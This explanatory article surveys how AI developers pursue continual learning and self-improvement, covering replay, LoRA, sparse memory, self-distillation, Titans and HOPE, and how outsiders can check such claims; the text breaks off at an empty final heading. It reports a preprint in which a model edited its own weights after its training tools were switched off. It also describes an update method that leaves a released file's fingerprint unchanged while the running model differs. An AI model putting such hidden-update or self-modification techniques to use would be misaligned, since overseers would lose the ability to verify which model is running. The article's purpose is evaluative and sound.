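# How AI labs pursue continual learning and self-improvement, and how to verify their claims

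## What continual learning and self-improvement mean

Continual learning is the ability of an AI model to keep gaining knowledge and skill after its release without losing what it had before. Self-improvement is any process in which an AI system's own work makes that system, or its successor, better. Companies that build large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, have made claims about both.

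"Continual learning" and "self-improvement" can each refer to several techniques, which is the main reason outsiders find claims about them hard to check. An assistant that keeps notes about its user and one whose underlying model has changed may behave identically the next day. Telling them apart requires knowing roughly how a model is made and which parts of it can change afterwards.

### How developers make a language model

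A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and code that uses them to predict text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates training with the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". At first, the model's guesses are close to random. Training shifts the weights slightly to make plausible words more probable, and over millions of sentences the guesses become good. According to OpenAI, the model stores what it has learned in the adjusted weights and doesn't keep copies of the sentences.

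Developers do this in stages, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, describes. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer trains the model on an enormous and varied body of text (and often images or audio) for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5, for example, reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, where a token is a word or a piece of one.

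Pretraining produces a model with broad knowledge but little direction, so the developer trains it further. Fine-tuning trains the model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as radiological images for a model with a medical use. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an answer, the answer receives a score, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score may reflect human preferences or, for mathematics and code, an automatic check of whether the answer is right. *GPT-5.5*, OpenAI's safety documentation for the model of that name, describes using reinforcement learning to train models that reason at length before they answer.

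All of these stages change the weights, which normally stop changing at release. Anthropic states in the system card (the safety and capability document) for Claude Opus 5 that the model's knowledge ends in May 2026. The model can get information about later events only from its context, which is the text available to it while it answers. This includes the user's message, the conversation so far, any documents or search results, and any standing instructions the product adds. The essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* equates a context of 128,000 tokens with a 300-page book, and a model can pick up a new notation or writing style from a few examples in its context. But using the context doesn't change the weights, and the context is lost when the conversation ends.

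Products work around this by keeping notes, files or databases outside the weights, known as external memory. The system writes to this memory and later copies its contents back into the context.

### Why the weights stay fixed after release

One reason is that test results describe one particular set of numbers. Anthropic, for example, took several snapshots of Claude Opus 5 during its training and, unless it notes otherwise, reports results for the final one. If the numbers kept changing, the model in use would gradually stop being the model that Anthropic tested. The computer scientist Yejin Choi raised this worry at Davos, according to *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. She said that earlier safety tests may no longer be valid for models that go on learning. The article also warns that hostile users could easily turn a model racist if it updated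 on every piece of user feedback, and that even well-meaning users might gradually undo its original training.

Updating weights separately for each user would also cost more. A provider answers many users at once in batches that share one set of weights, and *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* explains that giving each user a separately changing set would break up those batches.

The oldest obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a model trains on something new. *Always-On Agents* (2026) traces the finding to McCloskey and Cohen's 1989 work on early neural networks. Forgetting happens because the same weights serve many skills, so adjusting them for a new task can overwrite what solved the old one. Transformer reports that modern language models are no less prone to it.

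Researchers describe a trade-off between stability and plasticity. *FIRE* (2026) defines stability as the ability to preserve earlier knowledge when new data arrives, and plasticity as the ability to adapt to new tasks. Too much of either damages the other. A low rate of forgetting therefore proves little by itself, because a model that doesn't change at all forgets nothing. *From Weights to Features* (2026) calls this failure "intransigence" and treats retention and new learning as separate requirements. That seems right, and it means a developer who reports that a model kept its old skills should also report how much it learned. *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem* (2026) describes the same trade-off across the successive rounds of training that developers already use to keep their models up to date.

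Definitions of continual learning differ on whether a model must learn during deployment, which matters for checking claims. The common laboratory set-up, which *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models* (2026) describes, doesn't require this. It trains a model on a sequence of tasks and then tests it on every task so far. *Implications of continual learning for LLM agents* defines an effective continual learner as one that constantly undergoes lasting updates during deployment, gains useful knowledge or skill from them efficiently, and does not catastrophically forget. A method could therefore score well in the laboratory set-up even if the product that uses it never changes after release.

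### One correction and four places to keep it

Suppose an employee asks an AI assistant to file a contract, and the assistant files it by signature date. She tells it that her company files contracts by expiry date, and it moves the contract to the right folder. What happens to the correction after that?

A user's correction may stay only in the context, where it affects only her conversation. When she opens a new chat the next day, the assistant makes the same mistake. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which a patient functions normally from moment to moment but forms no new memories.

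The product may instead save the correction to external memory. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists the sources this feature can draw on, including past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions and files. The correction then lasts until somebody deletes or replaces the note, provided the system retrieves it when a contract comes up. According to OpenAI's *Memory FAQ (Business Version)*, memories in ChatGPT Business belong to one account and users cannot transfer them, even to colleagues in the same workspace, so each colleague has to make the same correction again. If the employee had put the rule in an instruction file that the whole team's assistants load at the start of each session, everyone on the team would have it. Neither method changes the model's weights. According to *Always-On Agents*, today's long-running agents adapt mostly in this way. Developers disagree about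 whether enough context and good enough notes make changes to the weights unnecessary.

A third possibility is that the correction changes the weights, so the assistant no longer needs a note. If all customers share one set of weights, a rule that is right for this company could also change how the assistant files documents for every other customer. If the company has its own copy, or its own small add-on to a fixed shared model (a low-rank update), all its staff get the rule and nobody else does. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes firms paying for such copies, trained on their internal documents and code, as a future possibility rather than a product on sale. The new knowledge lasts until later training overwrites it or the developer replaces the underlying model, and then someone has to add it again. A clumsy update can also cause forgetting. For example, an update about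 contracts might make the assistant worse at handling invoices.

Finally, the correction may reach only the next version of the model, through its training data. OpenAI lists information from users among its three main sources for that data, but by default it does not train on data from ChatGPT Business workspaces, including memories, so this employee's correction would stay in her own account. Even if a developer trains on conversations, one remark about one company's folders would be a tiny part of trillions of tokens, and the developer would have little reason to want the model to learn it. A later model could learn something more general from thousands of such exchanges, perhaps to ask about local conventions before filing anything. That improvement would last and reach every user, but it would come months later and would not include the rule itself.

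It is hard to tell how much retraining a new version involves. Transformer describes developers as having to retrain on all the old data plus anything new. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes keeping a model current through continual fine-tuning and access to external databases, without a full repeat of pretraining. Both descriptions may be true of different releases. The report acknowledges that public knowledge of how the most advanced models are developed is limited.

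The employee sees the same correctly filed contract in all these cases. She could narrow down the cause by opening a new chat, deleting the saved note or trying a colleague's account, but none of these tests would let her inspect the model's weights.

### Three things that people call self-improvement

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and found that they use the same terms for very different ambitions. At the modest end, a model rereads its draft and fixes an error, which improves that answer but has no effect after the task ends. Three other uses of "self-improvement" involve changes that last.

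In one, a model trains on its own outputs. It generates answers, a check separates the good ones from the bad, and training on the good ones changes the model's weights. The filing assistant might invent a thousand practice contracts, file them, have a simple program compare each folder with the expiry date, and train on the cases it got right. The method depends on the check. Chen and colleagues report that such training works where answers can be checked, as in code and mathematics, and degrades where they can't.

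In another, an agent rewrites its own code or instructions. An agent is a model running in a loop with tools, so that it can act, look at the result and act again. The software around the model includes its instructions, tools and stored notes. The filing assistant might add the expiry rule to its instruction file, or write a small script that reads the date off each contract. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of STOP, which modifies the software around a language model but not the model itself. An instruction file edited in this way is also external memory, so a company could truthfully advertise the same feature as continual learning or as self-improvement.

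The remaining use covers AI systems that do research for their successors. They write training code, run experiments or propose new methods, and the benefit shows up in a different model. An assistant doing this might test which training methods make the next assistant better at taking corrections, rather than learn the filing rule itself. This kind is the hardest for outsiders to examine because, as Chen and colleagues note, they can see practice inside the leading companies only through what those companies publish.

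One experiment falls somewhere between the first two uses of the word. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes how researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and five other universities gave a model access to its own 27 billion weights and switched off its training tools. The model edited some of the weights directly, rather than training on its outputs or changing only the software around itself.

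"Recursive" self-improvement is a further claim, and its definition also varies. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) requires only that an AI system take part in modifying itself, keep the changes, and use the revised system from then on, both for further improvement and for ordinary work. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* sets a narrower test, requiring the retained change to alter how the next improvement comes about. A better procedure for turning corrections into notes would pass this test, but a note about contract folders would not. Recursive self-improvement in the full sense also requires each improved system to speed up the making of the next.

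Self-improvement does not require a single program to rewrite itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the loop can run through people, AI agents, automated tests and data centres together, but that AI doing a growing share of the work does not demonstrate a sustained loop. The Illinois experiment does not demonstrate one either, because each session started again from the original weights and its gains did not carry over to the next.

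### Four questions to ask of a claim

A claim about continual learning or self-improvement raises four questions: whether the method exists, whether it is used in the product or only in the lab, how large its effect is, and whether it caused the gain. The answers are largely independent, and much confusion comes from treating evidence for one as evidence for the rest.

Whether a method exists is usually the easiest question to settle, because researchers publish their work. In October 2026, for example, Ali Behrouz and Vahab Mirrokni of Google Research described a "sleep" phase in which a model stops taking input and moves recently acquired information into longer-lasting weights. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* reports encouraging results, including almost no loss of earlier languages as the model learned new ones. However,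 the article's argument about the effect on Google's products depends on Google using the method in them, which publication of the method doesn't establish.

The size of an improvement needs a separate check because a striking description can be accurate whether the gain is large or small. "An AI model rewrote its own weights" is a fair account of the Illinois preprint. The Rio Times reports that in the main series of eight sessions, the model submitted three edits and withdrew five. The best edit raised accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 mathematics problems that the model had not seen. A second gained 4.0 points, and a third gained 0.5, too little to distinguish from luck. Three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or broke themselves. The newspaper found no independent replication as of 26 November 2026.

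The cause of an improvement is the hardest thing to establish. Suppose the company's share of misfiled contracts falls from 12% to 3% over a month, and the vendor credits the assistant's ability to learn. In the same month, the vendor also released a stronger model and the staff got better at phrasing requests. A fair test would run the same model on the same contracts with the saved corrections switched on and then off. Such a comparison is much harder to arrange for a whole company's research. Anthropic considers cause in its risk assessment of Claude Opus 5, where one test is whether the pace of its AI progress shows a sustained doubling that is "AI-attributable". It reports seeing no such doubling. Faster releases or higher scores alone don't show how much of the change came from AI and how much from additional chips or people.

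## Experiments that teach a model by changing its weights

The simplest way to put a new fact into a model's weights is to fine-tune the model on text that states the fact. Researchers call this full fine-tuning when training can change every weight. The model soon repeats the fact, but the procedure does nothing to preserve what it learned earlier.

Researchers have tried several ways of adding that protection. Most of their experiments use small open models, whose weights anyone can download, and train them between periods of use. (Google's Titans and HOPE take a different approach and change some of their weights while they run.)

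### Replay

Replay mixes old material into the new training. A developer teaching the filing assistant to sort contracts by expiry date would include arithmetic, general knowledge and ordinary conversation in the same batches as the contracts. If a weight change helps with contracts but harms arithmetic, errors on the arithmetic examples rise and training corrects for it.

The company that made a model has the old material, but someone who downloaded the model usually doesn't. In *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026) tested a substitute, in which a frozen copy of the model, saved before the update, writes the practice questions and answers. They taught a text-classification task to Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights from the Chinese company Alibaba, then tested four abilities that the replay material did not cover. Without replay, average accuracy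 on those abilities fell by 4.34 percentage points. Replaying a single old task reduced the fall only slightly, to 3.99 points. Accuracy rose by 0.86 points with replay of real examples from four old tasks, and by 1.07 points with examples written by the frozen copy for the same tasks. The model learned the new task about equally well each time.

Replay can also reduce how much a model improves on the new task. In a separate test on medical questions, Cho and colleagues fixed the number of training examples at 256 and used 59 of them for self-written replay. The worst loss on an old ability shrank from 1.56 points to 0.68, but the gain on the new task also shrank, from 1.17 points to 0.49. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* that the need for replay grows over time, because a model with more experience has more to rehearse.

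Cho and colleagues also found that average accuracy can hide forgetting. In one run, average accuracy on old tasks changed by only 0.05 points because the model lost the right answer on 3.56% of the questions and gained it on 3.61%. The size of each training step also had a large effect. With very small steps, Qwen3-1.7B gained 12 points on the new task and kept 97% of its earlier correct answers. With steps a hundred times larger, it got worse at the new task and kept only 33%. A comparison between two methods can therefore depend on how carefully the researchers tuned each one.

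### Low-rank adaptation

Low-rank adaptation, usually called LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and learns a correction to add to them. Most of a language model's weights sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices. For one such matrix W, the method computes

W' = W + BA

where B is a tall, thin matrix and A is a short, wide one. Training adjusts only B and A. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, so each holds 65,536 numbers. Together that makes 131,072, or about 0.8% of the original. A developer can store this small correction as a separate file, remove it later, or merge it permanently into W.

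LoRA can alter every weight in W, not just 0.8% of them, because multiplying B by A gives a full 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. The rank limits how varied the changes can be, but not how many weights they affect. Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* that a LoRA update for one topic can still affect how the model handles everything else.

One response is to protect the weights that older tasks depend on. In *Attribution-Guided Continual Learning for Large Language Models*, Liu, Wan and colleagues (2026) estimate how much each weight contributes to an earlier task, then allow only small updates to the important ones. When they trained a 3-billion-weight Llama model on summarising and code completion separately, the two tasks relied on largely different weights. The important weights overlapped much more when they trained the tasks one after the other, so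 learning the second task was likely to disturb the first.

### Sparse memory fine-tuning

In October 2025, Lin and colleagues at Meta and the University of California, Berkeley tried restricting each update to a tiny part of the model. Language models contain feed-forward blocks, which use all their weights to process every token. In a 22-layer model with 1.3 billion weights, the team replaced one of these blocks with a table of a million memory slots. The model looks up only a few dozen slots for each token.

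This design alone did not prevent forgetting, because some slots serve general purposes such as grammar, and new facts use those slots too. The method therefore scores each slot with a formula from document search:

score = (the slot's share of lookups on the new material) × log[(N + 1) / (n + 1)]

N is the number of batches in a sample of general text, and n is the number of those batches that use the slot. With 1,000 general batches, a slot that all of them use gets a multiplier of log(1), which is zero, so it scores zero however heavily the new fact relies on it. A slot that only nine of them use gets a multiplier of about 4.6. Training then changes only the highest-scoring slots (500 of the million in the main experiment).

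Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one at a time and tested it on a separate set of general questions. Relative to its starting level, the score on those questions fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, 71% after LoRA and 11% after sparse memory fine-tuning, which learned the new facts at least as well. Part of the advantage came from the optimiser, the rule that turns errors into weight changes, because the team used the best one it found for each method. They report that the sparse method still forgot less when all three used the same optimiser, but by a smaller margin.

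The main practical obstacle is that the model must have memory slots. Goyal and colleagues tried adding them to an existing model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion weights. They replaced three feed-forward blocks with untrained memory tables, which damaged the model, and then repaired it by training the tables on general conversations. The repaired model learned new facts faster with sparse updates than with full fine-tuning, and lost less of its mathematical ability. A new rule for choosing slots helped on one set of facts but caused slightly more forgetting on another. The experiment did not include LoRA, so it only partly repeats the 2025 comparison.

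### Models that teach themselves

A model can often apply information in its context that it could not supply from its weights, and self-distillation uses this ability to train the weights. It starts with two copies of one model. The "teacher" has a new rule in its context, for example that this company files contracts by expiry date, and the "student" does not. Both get the same question about where a contract belongs. The teacher gives a high probability to the right folder, and training adjusts the student's weights until its probabilities resemble the teacher's. The student should then apply the rule without having it in its context.

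The two copies need a text on which to compare their probabilities. *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026) tests two ways of producing it. In the off-policy version, the teacher writes an answer in advance and the student learns from that fixed text. In the on-policy version, the student writes its own answer and the teacher supplies the probabilities it would have given at each point, so the student gets corrections to what it tends to write.

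SEAL (Self-Adapting Language Models), a 2025 system from MIT, trains a model to write its own training data. The model reads a passage and writes study material from it, such as a list of implications. A copy of the model trains on that material and then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. Reinforcement learning uses the score as a reward, making the model more likely to write material that leads to good scores. Every attempt requires a round of training and a test, so the method takes a lot of compute. Because the reward comes from questions about the new passage, it doesn't by itself penalise the model for forgetting older material.

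### How far an update moves a model

All these methods raise the question of what determines how much a model forgets. To investigate this, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained copies of Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools. Some copies learned from supplied answers and others by reinforcement learning, with a reward only for being right. Both kinds of training could reach similar scores on the new task, but the copies trained by reinforcement learning kept their older abilities almost intact, while the others lost a good deal.

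The best predictor of forgetting was a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original model, π₀, and the updated one, π:

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y) × log[π₀(y) / π(y)]

For each possible answer y, the formula divides the original model's probability of giving y by the trained model's, takes the logarithm, and multiplies the result by the original model's probability. It then sums these values over all answers. The researchers averaged this sum over prompts from the new task. The result is zero if the probabilities haven't changed, and large if training has made the original model's usual answers rare.

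Suppose the original model splits its probability equally between two correct wordings of an answer. If training shifts the split to 60:40, the divergence is about 0.02. If it shifts the split to 90:10, the divergence is about 0.51, or 25 times as much, although the model is always right in both cases. Reinforcement learning tends to produce the smaller kind of shift because it increases the frequency of good answers the model already gives. Training on supplied answers can shift the model towards wording it would rarely have chosen.

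Shenfeld and colleagues checked this explanation in a small image-recognition network, where they could work out which set of correct labels was closest to the network's existing behaviour. Training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. So the amount of forgetting depended on the answers the network learned from. In this network, KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for between 34% and 58%.

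The relationship is looser in language models. In the Qwen experiments the figure was 71%. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52, which on a straight-line fit accounts for about 27% of the variation. A larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues call their result an "empirical forgetting law", which seems too strong. It is still a useful rule of thumb, partly because a developer can measure the divergence on new-task prompts without the old training data.

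### Twenty facts in sequence

O'Neill and colleagues tested whether a model can keep learning facts one after another. They taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it gets cold enough. They trained each fact as a rank-16 LoRA update and merged it into the weights before starting on the next. Then they asked about the first nineteen without giving the model any reminder. Some questions required the model to state a fact, and others required it to use one, for instance to decide whether a Zorvathine container would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen.

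The researchers compared five kinds of training. The first repeated the same statement of the fact in two formats. The second used 24 varied examples, including paraphrases, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact. The other three were forms of self-distillation that used the prompts from the varied examples. Two of these were on-policy and differed in the direction of the KL divergence.

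| Training for every fact | Questions about facts 1–19 answered correctly after fact 20 |
|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 1% |
| Off-policy self-distillation | 13% |
| On-policy self-distillation, forward KL | 27% |
| On-policy self-distillation, reverse KL | 31% |
| Varied examples | 46% |

These percentages are shares of questions, so 46% does not mean that nine facts survived intact. Across three runs with nineteen earlier facts each, the model failed every question about a fact in 54 of 57 cases with repeated statements, and in three of 57 with varied examples. With varied examples, then, the model could answer some but not all of the questions about most facts. A second set of invented facts gave a similar gap in the share of questions answered correctly, 36.8% with varied examples against 2.9% with repeated statements.

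O'Neill and colleagues found that how well a model remembered a fact depended mainly on how they taught it later facts. They taught the model one fact, followed it with ten more, and varied the training for the first fact and for the later ones separately. When the later facts came as repeated statements, the model correctly answered 8–9% of questions about the first fact, regardless of how it had learned that fact. When the later facts came as varied examples, it correctly answered 44–48%.

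One possible explanation is that successive LoRA updates interfere with one another, so the team added a penalty that pushed each new update into directions the earlier ones had not used. The overlap between updates fell by more than half. Accuracy on the harder questions was 46.7% with the penalty and 44.4% without it, too small a difference to show a benefit.

Even when the model failed every question about a fact, some trace of the fact usually remained. The researchers tracked the probability that the model gave to a standard sentence stating each fact. Among the 54 facts with complete failures, the median fact kept 69% of the rise in log-probability that its own training had produced. For example, suppose training raises a sentence's log-probability from −40 to −10. If 69% of that gain remains, the log-probability is now about −19. The sentence is still far more likely than it was before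 training, but the model can answer with something else that is now even more likely. In these cases, 69% of the wrong answers contained material from a fact the model had learned later.

This suggests that the model had lost access to the facts without losing them entirely, but the evidence is indirect because the researchers did not show that anyone could recover the missing answers. The model's average score on a mixed set of mathematics, knowledge and formatting questions also dropped from 81.0% to 62.3% after twenty updates with varied examples. Repeating one sentence changed the weights more than the varied examples did, so the varied examples may have done better partly because they changed the model less, as the KL result would predict.

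Under the study's more lenient grading, the unmodified model answered 91% of questions correctly when the relevant fact was in its prompt, and 4% when it wasn't. For one company's filing rule, saving a note to include in the prompt looks like a better choice than changing the model's weights.

### Learning from use

The studies so far gave the model correct material, but a model that learns on the job has to learn from its own attempts, some of which are wrong.

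In *CLaaS* (2026), Fallah, Naihin and colleagues built a system that trains a model while it serves users through an ordinary chat interface. The system saves each conversation with a score, trains a LoRA correction on random samples of recent conversations, and loads the updated correction into the running model. In their test, Qwen3-8B had to obey a set of complicated rules while another model tried to persuade it to break them, adapting its attacks as Qwen3-8B improved. The test used 100 scenarios, which arrived in five groups of twenty.

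The untrained model resisted 27.2% of the time. Putting examples from earlier scenarios into its context didn't help (24.1%). Two standard reinforcement learning methods raised the figure to 43.9% and 49.0%, and a form of self-distillation that learns from written feedback raised it to 75.2%. The 75.2% includes scenarios the model had already trained on, so a fairer measure is its average on groups it hadn't yet trained on, which was 61.2%, compared with 28.3% with examples in context. The paper also reports less forgetting, but it measures this on earlier scenarios of the same kind, so we don't know whether the model became worse at mathematics or translation.

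An automatic checker scored every conversation in that experiment, but few conversations with real users have one. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) examined what happens when the score is less reliable. Qwen3-0.6B worked through thirty tasks a day in a simulated online shop. Each night it trained a LoRA correction on the attempts a judge had accepted and a replay of recent lessons. The study followed 127 separate runs across this and a second benchmark, some for a year.

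When the judge knew the true outcome, the model's score rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own attempts, its score reached 55 by day 7 but fell to 27 by day 14. In five runs that each lasted a year, the model also considered the user's comments when judging itself. The average score across these runs peaked at 52 around day 6, returned to its starting level by day 14 and ended the year at 5. Four designs of LoRA correction failed to stop the decline.

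Kongsilp then had a separate model do the judging by reading customers' reactions. One version wrongly counted polite thanks as success, and three of its five runs collapsed after the first night. A stricter version ignored any reaction that was not a clear verdict. On day 14, four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60, close to the score of the model that learned from true outcomes. By day 60 those four had fallen to between 9 and 22, a decline that a two-week trial would have missed, even though few of their lessons were wrong.

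Customers can also be sincerely mistaken. On the second benchmark, a simulated customer service desk, customers could not see whether the agent had changed their booking. About 80% of the conversations that the judge accepted were failures in which the customer had thanked the agent. The share of test tasks that a 1.7-billion-weight model completed fell from 23% to 4% in thirty days. Training only on true successes also lowered it, to 13%. Nearly three quarters of those successes were airline requests, and the model's completion rate on such requests rose from 28% to 35%. Its rate on telephone support, which it never practised, fell from 32% to 10%. Kongsilp suggests that such unbalanced training data may narrow a model's skills, but did not test this.

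The gains in the online shop were also narrower than they appear from the scores, because the model had mostly learned to complete orders. Before training, it bought something in only 19% of test tasks and usually ran out of steps. After two weeks of learning from true outcomes, it bought something in 99% of them, but its purchases matched the requests no better than before.

### Updates that leave the released file unchanged

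*In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to teach a model without changing its file, so an outsider who checked that file for changes would not detect the update. Developers often shrink a model by rounding each weight to one of sixteen values, which takes four bits to store. If two neighbouring values are 0.1 and 0.2, a weight can move from 0.10 to 0.14 and still round to 0.1, so its four-bit code stays the same. The method stores new knowledge in these small movements and keeps them in a separate file.

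Rounding the updated weights again gives back the original release exactly, and removing the extra file undoes the lesson. But while the extra file is in use, the model that answers users differs from the released one, so a matching fingerprint for the released file doesn't prove that the running model is unchanged.

The technique still depends on replay to limit forgetting. In one sequence, replaying earlier material raised the share of the first task that the model retained after five more updates from 19.3% to 84.8%. In two runs of six tasks, an 8-billion-weight model kept at least 92.8% of what it had first learned from each earlier task. To make room for more updates, the researchers re-rounded the weights after every second task, which does produce a new release file. The model also became harder to teach. In one of the runs, its score on a newly taught task fell from 0.761 for the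 first task to 0.376 for the last.

### From small models to frontier models

Small open models let researchers change one thing at a time. O'Neill and colleagues kept the facts, the questions and the model fixed and changed only the wording of the examples, and others can repeat the test. Experiments like this can show that a method works under stated conditions, or that a particular failure can happen. They also show outsiders what to ask for, such as results after dozens of updates and tests of abilities the new training didn't cover.

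These experiments are a poor guide to how much a frontier model would forget. Shenfeld and colleagues write that larger models forget less, Fallah and colleagues write that they forget more, and both cite the same earlier study. In the experiments of Cho and colleagues, models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights kept 88.7%, 93.3% and 96.0% of their earlier correct answers under the same replay. Only the largest of the three benefited from choosing which old tasks to rehearse. The improvement with size is encouraging, but it covers a narrow range of small models. The largest model trained on new material in any of these studies, in the in-cell experiments of Liu and colleagues, has 27 billion weights. The scores also don't show which method is best, because the studies use different models, tasks and measures of forgetting.

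Frontier developers also work under easier conditions in some respects. They can replay their original training data, combine thousands of lessons in one update instead of teaching one fact at a time, and test an update and discard it before any customer sees it. A method that fails on a 0.6-billion-weight model that trains itself every night might therefore work well inside a large company. That possibility is not evidence that any company has used the method to retrain a product on user feedback.

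## Experiments with memory that changes while the model runs

Some systems learn while in use, without a separate round of training. One way is to give the model fast weights, a small set that changes while the model runs, alongside a larger set that stays fixed or changes slowly. Another is to keep all the weights fixed and store what the system learns in external memory. Both approaches avoid overwriting the main weights, but a system can still lose what it has stored or apply it in the wrong context.

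### Titans

A standard language model, or transformer, keeps a record of every token in its context and uses that record to produce each new token. This takes a lot of computation for long texts, and the model has no access to anything outside the context. In December 2024, Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google Research published Titans, a design that adds a small neural network as a long-term memory. Titans describes how this network updates its own weights whenever the input is surprising, while the larger core model stays frozen.

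The memory stores pairs of keys and values. A key works like a label, and a value like the content filed under it. For the assistant that files contracts, the key might represent "how this company files contracts" and the value "by expiry date", although in practice both are lists of numbers that the model computes from each token. The memory M takes the key k and tries to predict the value v. Its error is the squared distance between the prediction and the actual value:

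ℓ(M) = ‖M(k) − v‖²

A large error means that the memory did not predict what the model has just read, and this is the sense in which Titans measures surprise. The gradient of the error, ∇ℓ, gives the direction in which a change to the memory's weights would increase the error fastest. Titans moves the weights the opposite way, using two equations:

Sₜ = ηSₜ₋₁ − θ∇ℓ(Mₜ₋₁)

Mₜ = (1 − α)Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ

The first equation computes the change, S. The number θ sets the step size, and η sets how much of the previous change carries over. This carry-over, called momentum, helps because the words that follow a surprising one often matter too, even if they are predictable. The second equation shrinks the old memory by a fraction α and adds the change, so old material gradually fades. Titans computes θ, η and α from the text as it reads, so it can store more from one passage than from another.

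Suppose the memory is a single number, M = 0.50, and predicts a value by multiplying the key by M. The next token has a key of 1 and a value of 0.90. The prediction is 0.50, which is 0.40 too low, and the gradient is 2 × (0.50 − 0.90) × 1 = −0.80. Let θ = 0.1, η = 0.6 and α = 0.02, and let the previous change be 0.05. Then:

S = 0.6 × 0.05 − 0.1 × (−0.80) = 0.03 + 0.08 = 0.11

M = 0.98 × 0.50 + 0.11 = 0.60

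The memory now predicts 0.60 for this key, which is closer to 0.90. If the same pair arrives again, the gradient is −0.60, so the surprise is smaller. A real memory has many weights in several layers, but it follows the same rule.

This is real learning, but it doesn't necessarily last. The memory normally starts each new text from the same initial weights, so what it learned from one document is gone when the next begins. To remember a filing rule until tomorrow, a product would have to save a separate copy of the fast weights for each user or company, or move their contents somewhere more permanent. In October 2026, Behrouz and Vahab Mirrokni described a "sleep" phase meant to do the latter.

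### Nested Learning and HOPE

Titans has two update speeds. Its memory changes as the model reads text, while the core model stays fixed. Nested Learning, which Google published in November 2025, extends this to a range of speeds. One block of weights might update every few tokens, another every few thousand, and a third only after millions. The fast blocks adapt quickly to new material. The slow blocks rarely change, so they may still hold information that a fast block has overwritten.

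The Google team built a model called HOPE on this principle, starting from the Titans design. They trained versions with 760 million and 1.3 billion weights and tested them on predicting text, answering common-sense questions and finding a planted fact in a long passage. Transformer reported that HOPE outperformed standard transformers on several benchmarks. The researchers concluded that Nested Learning "offers a robust foundation" for closing the gap between today's forgetful models and the human brain.

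Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the method was not a breakthrough. He said the idea already existed and probably just makes the model "forget a little bit less". In his view, a system that learned as people do would collect its own training data from new experience, work out what problem it was trying to solve, and add what it learned without overwriting older memories. HOPE still depends on people to supply neatly packaged data. Liu also expects models with several learning systems to be hard to control, because it is unclear which part caused a mistake.

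Chris Paxton, a roboticist, objected to the experiment's small scale and described HOPE as "far from use on anything more than toy tasks". Google's Gemini 3 Pro has an estimated trillion weights, roughly 800 times as many as the larger HOPE model.

Google could answer Paxton by training a bigger HOPE, but Liu's objection would remain because the benchmarks did not test whether HOPE could pick up new skills in a real setting. HOPE's good scores on language tests show that it competes with a transformer of similar size. They are only indirect evidence that it would improve over months of use. When an investor asked how far the work had come towards continual learning, Behrouz replied that what he had explained might be enough, "but I doubt that".

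### Test-time training on long texts

Titans belongs to a family of methods called test-time training, in which a model trains on the text it is reading. The model reads a chunk, makes predictions about it, adjusts its fast weights to reduce the errors, and moves on to the next chunk. The text itself provides the correct answers. These methods are attractive for long documents because the fast weights stay the same size however much the model reads, whereas a transformer's record of its context keeps growing.

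*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, a July 2026 comparison from a team mainly at the University of California, Berkeley, includes a test of one such method, In-Place TTT. The model, Qwen3-8B, read companies' annual reports of about 10,000 to 13,000 tokens in chunks of up to 4,096 tokens, then predicted whether each company's share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. Over six years of reports, its accuracy ranged from 34.5% to 51.5% and averaged 46.9%, compared with around 50% for the untrained model.

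The paper attributes the failure to the design, which discards the fast-weight changes after each report and so prevents the model from learning a slow trend. That is plausible, but the model also failed to improve when the researchers briefly trained it in the ordinary way on each year's reports. Share prices are hard to predict, so the difficulty of the task may explain the failure as much as the reset does.

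### Notes, skill files and retrieved records

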